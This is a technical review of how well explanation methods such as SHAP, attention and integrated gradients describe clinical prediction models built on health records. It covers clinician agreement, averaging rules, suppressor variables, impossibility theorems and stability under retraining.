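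Even counting the matches took some judgement, because SHAP's list has three only if both "length of stay" and "planned the same day" count as versions of a stay of more than a day.

In general, agreement with doctors depends on two things that a single score can't separate:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses recognised risk factors | Agrees with doctors | Usually disagrees |
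| Model uses a shortcut | Disagrees with doctors | May agree |

The bottom row is a serious problem for anyone choosing a method by its agreement with doctors. Suppose a model uses recognised risk factors for 80% of patients and a billing artefact for the other 20%. A perfectly faithful method would agree with doctors for 80% of patients, while a method that always names a textbook risk factor, whatever the model does, would agree for all of them. A hospital that compared the two on agreement would choose the second, which would never reveal the artefact.

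Clinical knowledge is also incomplete. Cheong and colleagues note that researchers may later find that an event they had dismissed is important. Scoring against a fixed list of important events penalises a model that uses such an event before researchers recognise it, along with any faithful explanation of that model.

### Organ failure in intensive care

Yeo and colleagues built a standard for intensive care from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a widely used severity score that grades six organ systems from 0 to 4. For example, the kidneys get 1 point if creatinine is above 1.2 mg/dL and 4 points if it is above 5.0. They assigned each reading the grade of its organ system at that time, then checked whether readings with a grade above zero received higher attributions than the rest.

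They measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal reading ranks above a randomly chosen normal one. The table shows averages over three prediction tasks and two databases.

| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.570 | 0.539 | 0.554 | – | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.596 | 0.584 | 0.577 |
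| TimeSHAP | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.513 |
| Random | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.502 |

All of these scores are low. Even the best, 0.596, means that an abnormal reading outranked a normal one only about six times in ten. TimeSHAP scored barely above chance, which might be expected because it gives many readings the same score.

The scores behind the averages also vary widely. For the pretrained transformer's predictions of death, attention scored 0.468 on MIMIC-III, slightly worse than chance, and 0.624 on MIMIC-IV, although the architecture, task and clinical standard were the same.

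A low score may not be a fault. Only about 14% of the patients died in hospital, so many predictions must have been of low risk, and a model can reasonably base those on normal readings. Stable blood pressure and a normal acid balance are good reasons to expect survival, but highlighting them counts as a mistake under the SOFA standard. Yeo and colleagues call agreement with SOFA a necessary but not sufficient condition for clinical plausibility, but it doesn't seem necessary for patients at low risk.

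They also report deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, for the same explanations. Plausibility and faithfulness often didn't rise together. Replacing the averaging step in STraTS raised attention's deletion score more than fourfold for predictions of death on MIMIC-III, but lowered its agreement with SOFA from 0.611 to 0.542.

WinIT, which measures the effect of removing a feature over a window of time, agreed best with SOFA on STraTS, at 0.621. Its deletion score there was less than half that of integrated gradients.

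The concept dictionary, Yeo and colleagues' own method, produced the widest gap. For the first transformer's predictions of a long stay, its agreement with SOFA was 0.699 on MIMIC-III but only 0.312 on MIMIC-IV, so on MIMIC-IV it usually ranked normal readings above abnormal ones. The deletion scores were much closer, at 0.041 and 0.032. A researcher who saw only the agreement with SOFA might have concluded that the method worked on MIMIC-III but not on MIMIC-IV.

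### Clinicians who disagree with one another

A panel of clinicians can consider context that a severity score leaves out, but its members may not agree. Yeo and colleagues asked four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, to compare 50 pairs of explanations written by a language model. One explanation in each pair was based on the concept dictionary and the other on integrated gradients. The table gives the panel's majority votes and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

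| Question | Dictionary preferred | Integrated gradients preferred | Tie | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Which better reflects its source analysis? | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

The specialists disagreed partly because some called ties more readily than others. On the third question, one specialist called 45 of the 50 pairs ties and another called none. When two specialists both chose a side on the first question, they agreed 68% of the time. The panel's overall preference for the dictionary on that question is fairly clear, but one specialist's judgment of one explanation is weak evidence.

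The third question was whether the written paragraph matched the attributions. This is a narrow sense of faithfulness because it leaves out whether the attributions matched the model.

Further tests suggest the preference was largely for wording. With a second language model as the judge, the dictionary beat integrated gradients on clinical concepts by 33 to 15. When the researchers removed the clinical labels from the dictionary's patterns, the result was 24 to 23. When they instead let the language model sort the integrated gradients scores into concepts for each patient before writing, integrated gradients won by 39 to 11, although the scores had not changed.

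Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from almost any source. A hospital that displays these explanations could make a poor attribution method look convincing.

### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

An explanation could be useful without being fully faithful if it led doctors to better decisions. But much of the discussion has been about trust, including two studies of physicians that Brankovic and colleagues describe. In 2022, C.-F. Liu and colleagues found that physicians considered explainability very important to an AI tool's value and to their trust in it. In 2020, W. K. Diprose and colleagues found that physicians given a hypothetical case trusted a model more when its output came with an explanation. Both studies assumed that the explanations were consistent, but different methods often give different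 explanations for the same patient.

A plausible explanation can make a wrong prediction as convincing as a right one, so increasing trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (2021) tested how well explanations support people's decisions. Three groups of 20 people each used a different method: SHAP, LIME or CIU (contextual importance and utility). CIU supported their decisions best, and users found it easier to understand. But the participants were laypeople judging one set of medical images, so the result is little evidence of how a doctor would use SHAP values for a long patient record. The researchers suggest testing physicians who work in diagnostics next.

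A trial with doctors would have to separate the cases in which the model is right from those in which it is wrong. Suppose a model gives correct yes-or-no advice in 85% of cases, and doctors follow it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. They then make the correct decision in 71% of cases. If explanations lead them to follow it 90% of the time, again regardless of whether it is right, they are correct in 78% of cases, but they catch only 10% of the model's mistakes instead of 20%. Their accuracy improves only because they defer more often to a fairly good model, and any persuasive text could have had the same effect.

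## What can global and per-patient attributions show, and what can they not?

A global ranking of events is built from per-patient scores. For SHAP, the usual method is to average the absolute value of each code's score over many patients, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) explain in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*:

$$
I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\phi_{ij}|
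$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the score of code $j$ for patient $i$, and $m$ is the number of patients. The same formula works for LRP. An LSTM's attributions cover only the events that occurred, so the analyst also has to decide what to do with patients who don't have the code, and that decision can reverse the ranking.

### The averaging rule can reverse the ranking

Suppose half of all patients have a code for high blood pressure, which adds 0.02 to the predicted risk, and 1% have a code for a rare bleeding disorder, which adds 0.5. If patients without a code count as zero, the average contribution is 0.01 for high blood pressure and 0.005 for the bleeding disorder. If the analyst averages only over patients who have the code, the averages are 0.02 and 0.5, and the bleeding disorder ranks higher.

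| Averaging rule | High blood pressure | Bleeding disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score, all patients | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Absolute score, patients with the code | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| Standard deviation, all patients | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Absolute score, all patients, absent codes also scored | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The third row follows *InstaSHAP* (2025), which measures a feature's global importance by the variance of its SHAP values. Squaring gives large values extra weight, so the rare code ranks first even though most patients don't have it.

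The last row applies to models such as XGBoost, which have a column for every code. If such a model simply adds up the effects of its inputs, a code with effect $w$ and prevalence $p$ has an average absolute SHAP value of $2wp(1-p)$, because patients without the code receive a small score for its absence. The two codes then have almost the same average. An LSTM and XGBoost could therefore treat both codes identically and still produce different global rankings.

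Averaging a code's attributions over all patients shows how much it contributes to the model's predictions across the hospital. Averaging only over patients with the code shows how much it matters when it occurs, but a very rare code, such as one that only three patients have, can rank at the top by chance. The analyst should therefore set a minimum number of patients per code.

Analysts must also decide whether to add up or average the scores of a repeated code. A patient on dialysis may have the same code three times a week. Adding up its scores gives the code far more weight than averaging them does, so a frequently billed procedure can outrank a diagnosis that appears once.

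### Signs, timing and order

Suppose an anticoagulant raises the predicted risk by 0.1 for half of the patients who take it and lowers it by 0.1 for the other half. The signed average is zero, so the drug appears not to matter. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.1 but doesn't show the direction of the effect. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) points out that a feature can be important without having a stable positive or negative effect. A plot of all the individual scores would show both groups of patients.

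Attributions can also cancel out within one record. If one glucose reading scores +0.2 and another −0.2, their sum is 0, but the sum of their absolute values is 0.4.

Averaging also hides the effect of timing. If a recent infarction has an attribution of 0.30 and an old one 0.02, and the two are equally common, the average is 0.16, which is wrong for both. An analyst can avoid this by ranking "infarction in the last month" and "infarction more than five years ago" separately.

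The order of events is harder to preserve in a ranking. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of one patient's visits, RETAIN's predicted risk fell sharply, but a ranking of single codes cannot show that difference. A ranking of ordered pairs of codes could, but a vocabulary of 1,000 codes has 999,000 such pairs, and most would occur too rarely to give a useful average.

### A score of zero does not mean the model ignores the code

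A feature's SHAP value can happen to be zero for one patient even when the model depends on that feature. *InstaSHAP* gives the example of a model that computes $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $\cos(2\pi x_1)$, which is zero when $x_1$ is 0.25.

The average can be zero too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two inputs and placed all the data points on a ring. The function depends on the first input, but that input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on mixtures of different cases, many of which lie off the ring. They chose the function's values there so that the terms in the SHAP calculation cancelled.

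A trained network is unlikely to cancel so neatly by accident. But health records are like the ring because many combinations of codes never occur in them.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before running KernelSHAP and averaging the absolute scores. They prove that if a feature's average is then small, dropping it has little effect on the model's predictions, even if KernelSHAP estimates the SHAP values poorly. A large average is less informative, because the feature might matter only for combinations of values that no real patient could have. The method also needs a table with fixed columns, so it suits the code counts used by XGBoost better than the sequences used by an LSTM.

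### What each level is good for

Global rankings are most useful for finding problems with a model or its data. Someone who knows how the hospital records data can check the top 50 codes for ones that shouldn't be there, such as a code that staff enter only after the outcome occurs. The laboratory test in the infection rankings is a milder case, since ordering it suggests that a doctor already suspected an infection.

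A leaked code's rank also depends on which patients its attributions are averaged over. If the code adds 0.9 to the risk but appears in only one patient in 1,000, its average over all patients is 0.0009, which would probably put it far down the list. Averaged over only the patients who have it, it would be near the top. An audit should therefore use both lists.

Per-patient scores are better for checking one prediction. If the score for an infarction code accounts for most of a patient's predicted risk, a doctor can check whether the patient had an infarction or whether the code came from a suspected one that tests later ruled out. The global ranking doesn't help with this, because its top codes may not appear in the patient's record.

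In both uses, the score is a reason to check something else, such as the hospital's coding practice or the patient's notes. Reading the scores as medical findings causes problems. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it models, and an attribution directly describes only the model.

### A drug that marks severe illness

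A drug can raise the predicted risk even if it saves lives, because doctors give it to the sickest patients.

| Group | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe infection | 54 of 180 (30%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Mild infection | 4 of 80 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| All patients | 58 of 260 (22%) | 43 of 740 (6%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in severe infections and makes no difference in mild ones. But if the records don't show severity, a model can only learn that treated patients die more often. It will predict a 22% risk of death for treated patients and 6% for the rest, and a faithful explanation will give the drug a large positive score. A hospital that stopped using the drug because of this score could expect nine more deaths among the 180 patients with severe infections.

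No attribution method can correct this, because the error isn't in the explanation. Recording severity would help, but nobody can be sure the record contains everything doctors considered when choosing the treatment.

Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) relied on this kind of link in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*. They used a recurrent network to predict acute kidney injury in intensive care, and treated antibiotics as a proxy for sepsis, a known risk factor. They also selected patients who developed a kidney injury after receiving a type of painkiller that can harm the kidneys. They note that even for these patients, the data don't show whether the drug caused the injury.

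### An input that helps only by correcting another

An input can receive a large score even if it has no relation to the outcome at all. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse a simple case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*:

$$
x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad y = z
$$

The outcome $y$ depends only on the signal $z$. The first input, $x_1$, contains the signal plus a disturbance $\eta$, and the second, $x_2$, contains only the disturbance. On its own, $x_2$ does not predict the outcome, but a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ removes the disturbance and predicts the outcome perfectly.

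Creatinine is a plausible clinical example. It builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, but muscular people also have more of it. Let $z$ be kidney failure and $\eta$ muscle mass, and assume the two are unrelated. For a muscular patient with failing kidneys, with $z = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, creatinine is 1.5 and the prediction is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If both inputs average zero in the background set, creatinine gets a SHAP value of 1.5 and muscle mass gets −0.5. A doctor could easily read the negative value as evidence that muscle protects the kidneys.

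The suppressor's score can be as large as that of the informative input. In a more general version with random noise, Wilming and colleagues show that the best possible linear model gives the two inputs weights in the ratio

$$
\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}
$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in each input and $c$ is the correlation between them. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01.

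LRP has the same difficulty. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof by Kindermans and colleagues that in linear models, LRP and gradient-based scores reduce to the model's weights, and the suppressor's weight isn't zero. Deletion tests don't detect the problem. Wilming and colleagues calculated that removing the suppressor worsens predictions, so a deletion test would confirm that it is important.

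Whether these scores are wrong depends on how importance is defined. They are wrong under the definition used by Wilming and colleagues, which requires an important input to have a statistical association with the outcome, but they are faithful to the model, which does use muscle mass. An analyst can check for the association directly. An input with a high score but no correlation with the outcome may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with other inputs.

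### Several codes for one disease

Diabetes can produce many entries in a record, including a diagnosis code, insulin prescriptions, HbA1c tests, and eye and foot examinations. Suppose these five together add 0.30 to a patient's predicted risk and the model relies on them equally, so each gets a score of 0.06. An infarction recorded as a single code with a score of 0.20 then ranks first, although diabetes contributes more in total.

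Adding up the scores of related codes for each patient, before taking absolute values, largely solves this. But someone has to decide which codes belong together, and an eye examination could belong with diabetes or with an unrelated eye disease.

Mincu and colleagues thought that ranking their network's 70,770 inputs one by one might not reveal a clinical state such as infection. They instead collected the network's internal activations from patients with and without a chosen state, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier gives a direction in the activations that represents the state, and they measured how much the prediction changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. In a synthetic test, an LSTM read ten series, and two hidden states each affected five of them. The method correctly showed that only one of the states influenced a given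 outcome. That result supports the method's faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the state causes the outcome.

How SHAP divides credit among related inputs depends on how it replaces the ones it removes. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the usual version, which they call interventional SHAP, with observational SHAP, which draws replacements only from cases that share the remaining inputs.

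A linear model trained on data from 25,535 people predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero because it wasn't an input to the model. Observational SHAP gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with the model's inputs.

Chen and colleagues argue that interventional and observational SHAP suit different purposes. For applicants refused a loan, changing the inputs that interventional SHAP ranked highest reduced the model's predicted risk of default much faster than changing those that observational SHAP ranked highest. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse model, which tends to keep one gene from each correlated group. Observational SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did. By the same reasoning, a hospital auditing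 a model should use interventional SHAP, and a researcher looking for candidate risk factors may prefer the observational version.

The genes it found were only candidates. Chen and colleagues could tell which of them affected the response because they had written the simulation. In real data, a gene can receive a high attribution simply because it is correlated with one that affects the response.

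### What an additive explanation cannot establish

Attributions can fail to show even how the model itself behaves. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. Both are also linear, meaning that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores are the sums of theirs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. The proof covers any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks.

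For example, suppose a patient has a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL, and no patient in the background set has a value between 1.8 and 2.2. In the original model, lowering the patient's creatinine to 1.9 lowers the predicted risk by 0.02. A second model adds to the original a function of creatinine alone that is +0.1 at 1.9, −0.1 at 2.1, and zero at 2.0 and outside the range from 1.8 to 2.2.

The added function is zero for this patient and for every background patient, so all its SHAP values are zero. By linearity, the new model has exactly the same SHAP values as the old one, so nobody could use them to tell the two models apart. But in the new model, lowering creatinine to 1.9 now raises the risk by 0.08.

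Integrated gradients also gives both models the same scores. LRP does as well if a separate branch of the network computes the added function and ends in a single neuron. That neuron's value is zero for this patient, so it receives no relevance.

The construction works only if the model is flexible enough to contain the extra bump and the background set isn't concentrated around the patient. A linear model isn't flexible enough. Each input's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, so the score shows the direction of the effect unless the input is exactly average.

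A similar problem arises with coded events, which can be removed but not lowered slightly. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.2 with no events, 0.7 with an infection code alone, 0.7 with an antibiotic code alone (because it suggests an infection that nobody coded) and 0.6 with both. Adding the antibiotic raises the predicted risk by 0.5 when there are no other events and lowers it by 0.1 when the infection is already coded, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.2. Yet deleting the antibiotic from a record with both codes would raise the predicted risk from 0.6 to 0.7.

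Bilodeau and colleagues discuss what this means for recourse, which is telling someone what to change to get a better prediction, and for detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature. They propose querying the model directly instead. For example, an analyst can lower creatinine to 1.9 in the record and run the model once more to see how the predicted risk changes. The altered record must still be realistic, as in any deletion test.

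### The defenders' replies

The theorem covers the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, read it as a result about what happens when the assumptions are too general. They studied smooth models and methods that are complete and linear and give zero to any input that never affects the output. For these methods, the scores equal

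$$
\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}
$$

where $x'$ is the baseline and $x_0$ is any chosen point. Under a further continuity condition, the size of the remainder is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the model's greatest curvature. If a model is nearly linear, all such methods therefore give nearly the same scores, and those scores do describe the model's local behaviour. The bump in the creatinine example has very high curvature, so this result doesn't rule it out.

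The bound gives little assurance for an LSTM that reads hundreds of events, because it grows with the number of inputs and with the network's curvature, which the gates can make large. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness is too restrictive. They drop it, keep linearity, and build attributions for complicated models from attributions for very simple ones.

Another defence, which Chen and colleagues made before Bilodeau and colleagues published their theorem, is that a score is meaningful once the analyst has stated the question. This is a good reply to the complaint that SHAP values depend on what replaces a removed event, but it doesn't answer the theorem, which applies even when the analyst has fixed the baseline.

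Medical ethicists disagree about whether post-hoc explanations are useful in practice. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), critics argue that any match between such an explanation and the model's reasoning is due to chance, and one group calls these explanations "fool's gold". The paper replies that an explanation can be valuable to clinicians without replicating the model's reasoning. That may be true, but only trials with clinicians can test it, because it is a claim about how they perform.

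### When methods disagree about the same records

Explanation methods often highlight different events in the same data. In *A Comparison of Explanations Given by Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Duell, Fan and colleagues (2021) applied SHAP, LIME and Scoped Rules, which explains predictions with if-then rules, to a large set of health records. The methods ranked different features highest in some circumstances, and Duell and colleagues suggest that clinical experts should examine the differences.

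In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with attention on a network that combines convolutional layers with a transformer. They predicted sepsis up to six hours ahead, using a public dataset of 40,336 intensive-care patients with 40 variables per hour.

| Variables | SHAP and attention |
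|---|---|
| Heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation, lactate | Both ranked them highly |
| Glucose, white blood cell count | Partly disagreed |
| Respiratory rate, temperature | Sometimes moderate attention despite low SHAP rankings |

SHAP generally ranked laboratory results that directly affected the predicted risk higher, while attention sometimes ranked vital signs that nurses and monitors record frequently higher. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues think the network uses the frequent readings as context. Their method may also contribute to the difference, because they filled in missing values with the median and averaged each variable's attention weight over all the hours. A blood test taken once a day therefore has a filled-in value for most hours, and its average attention can be low even if the network attends strongly to the one real result.

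They treat the two methods as complementary and regard agreement as a reason for more confidence. Agreement does support some confidence, but both rankings are averages over the whole dataset, so the methods can agree that lactate is important overall and still disagree about whether it mattered for a particular patient. We would also expect any two roughly accurate methods to agree on well-known signs of sepsis.

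SHAP values and attention weights measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong, let alone which one. Taking a vote among several methods would therefore combine measurements of different quantities. An analyst who needs to settle a disagreement about glucose can alter the glucose values and see how the prediction changes.

### How much do explanations change when the model is trained again?

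Training starts from random values, so training the same network twice produces two different models. Their explanations can differ even if the models are equally accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series* (Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues, 2020) measures these differences and uses them to estimate uncertainty.

They trained ten convolutional networks and explained each one with class activation mapping. This method scores a time step by adding up the activations of the last convolutional layer at that step, each multiplied by its weight in the output layer. They set negative scores to zero and scaled the rest to between 0 and 1. They then averaged each time step's scores over the ten networks and used the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. They removed any step whose standard deviation was above the average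 for that patient.

They used three datasets:

- 1,000 artificial waves of 250 steps, each with a short upward or downward spike. Nine steps in each wave counted as relevant.
- 200 electrocardiograms of 96 steps, each showing one heartbeat, either normal or from a patient with an infarction.
- Blood levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, over 20 days for 883 patients after gastrointestinal surgery in northern Norway. Of these patients, 232 developed an infection of the surgical wound.

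To measure consistency, they compared the highest-scored steps across ten separately trained networks, then across ten separately trained ensembles. The table shows the average share of steps in common.

| Steps compared | Waves, single network | Waves, ensemble | Electrocardiograms, single network | Electrocardiograms, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Top 10 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
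| Top 15 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

On the electrocardiograms, two single networks typically agreed on only about three of their top five steps. This is much better than the roughly 5% agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since two networks that highlight the same peak one step apart count as disagreeing. The difference is still large for networks that varied only in their random starting values.

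Ensembles were also slightly more accurate at finding the nine relevant steps in the artificial waves. They ranked 74% of these steps in the top nine, compared with 70% for single networks. This gain is much smaller than the gain in consistency. Averaging removes the random differences between networks, but it can't remove an error that they all share.

In two example patients, the patterns left after the filter removed uncertain steps make clinical sense. For one electrocardiogram of an infarction, the average scores highlighted three regions, but only an early steep rise remained after filtering. For a patient with a wound infection, only a rise in C-reactive protein around days 12 and 13 remained.

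However, the filter keeps the steps on which the ten networks disagree less than average for that patient, so some steps can pass even if the networks disagree about all of them. It may also remove some of the most important steps, because these have more room to vary, while steps that every network scores near zero have a small standard deviation. Showing the average with its standard deviation would avoid both problems.

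Wickstrøm and colleagues didn't test LSTMs, SHAP or LRP, but they note that the approach works with any explanation method for neural networks. SHAP has the advantage of being linear, so the average of ten networks' SHAP values equals the SHAP value of their average prediction if the networks share a background set. A hospital that uses the average prediction gets a faithful explanation of it. If the hospital uses only one network, the average explanation describes a model that isn't in use, and the spread across networks shows how much the explanation depends on the random start.

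### Ties instead of rankings

Attributions are least stable under retraining for codes that nearly always occur together, such as infarction and catheterisation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such codes can be faithful to each model, stay stable under retraining and place one code above the other in every pair. If two equally good models rank the codes in opposite orders, any single ranking must be wrong about one of the models. They checked the proof with the proof checker Lean.

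They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For two interchangeable features, the order changed in up to half of the retrained models. With boosted trees, the feature that the first tree happens to split on keeps an advantage in later trees. Under their assumptions, its importance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times that of the other feature, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9 this is about five, so one code can look five times as important as another that carries much of the same information.

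Their remedy is to average the SHAP values of many models and report a tie when the difference between two features is small compared with its variation. They give a formula for the number of models needed:

$$
M = \left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil
$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between the two features, and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies between models. If $\sigma$ is twice $\Delta$, 11 models are enough. With at least 25 models, Caraker and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of comparisons change order. If two codes are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models will separate them, so a tie is the correct result.

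Most of their experiments used tabular data and boosted trees, so the figures may not carry over to LSTMs. The argument about interchangeable codes still applies, because it doesn't depend on the type of model.

Taparugssanagorn and colleagues report much more stable results for sepsis. The rankings of their main network's ten most important features had an average correlation of 0.91 across different splits of the data. But these were global rankings, which average out much of the variation in individual explanations. Models trained on different splits also share many patients. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, any two training sets have three quarters of their patients in common. Per-patient explanations could therefore change a great deal even when the global ranking is stable, and a hospital that wants to show them to doctors would have to measure their stability separately.
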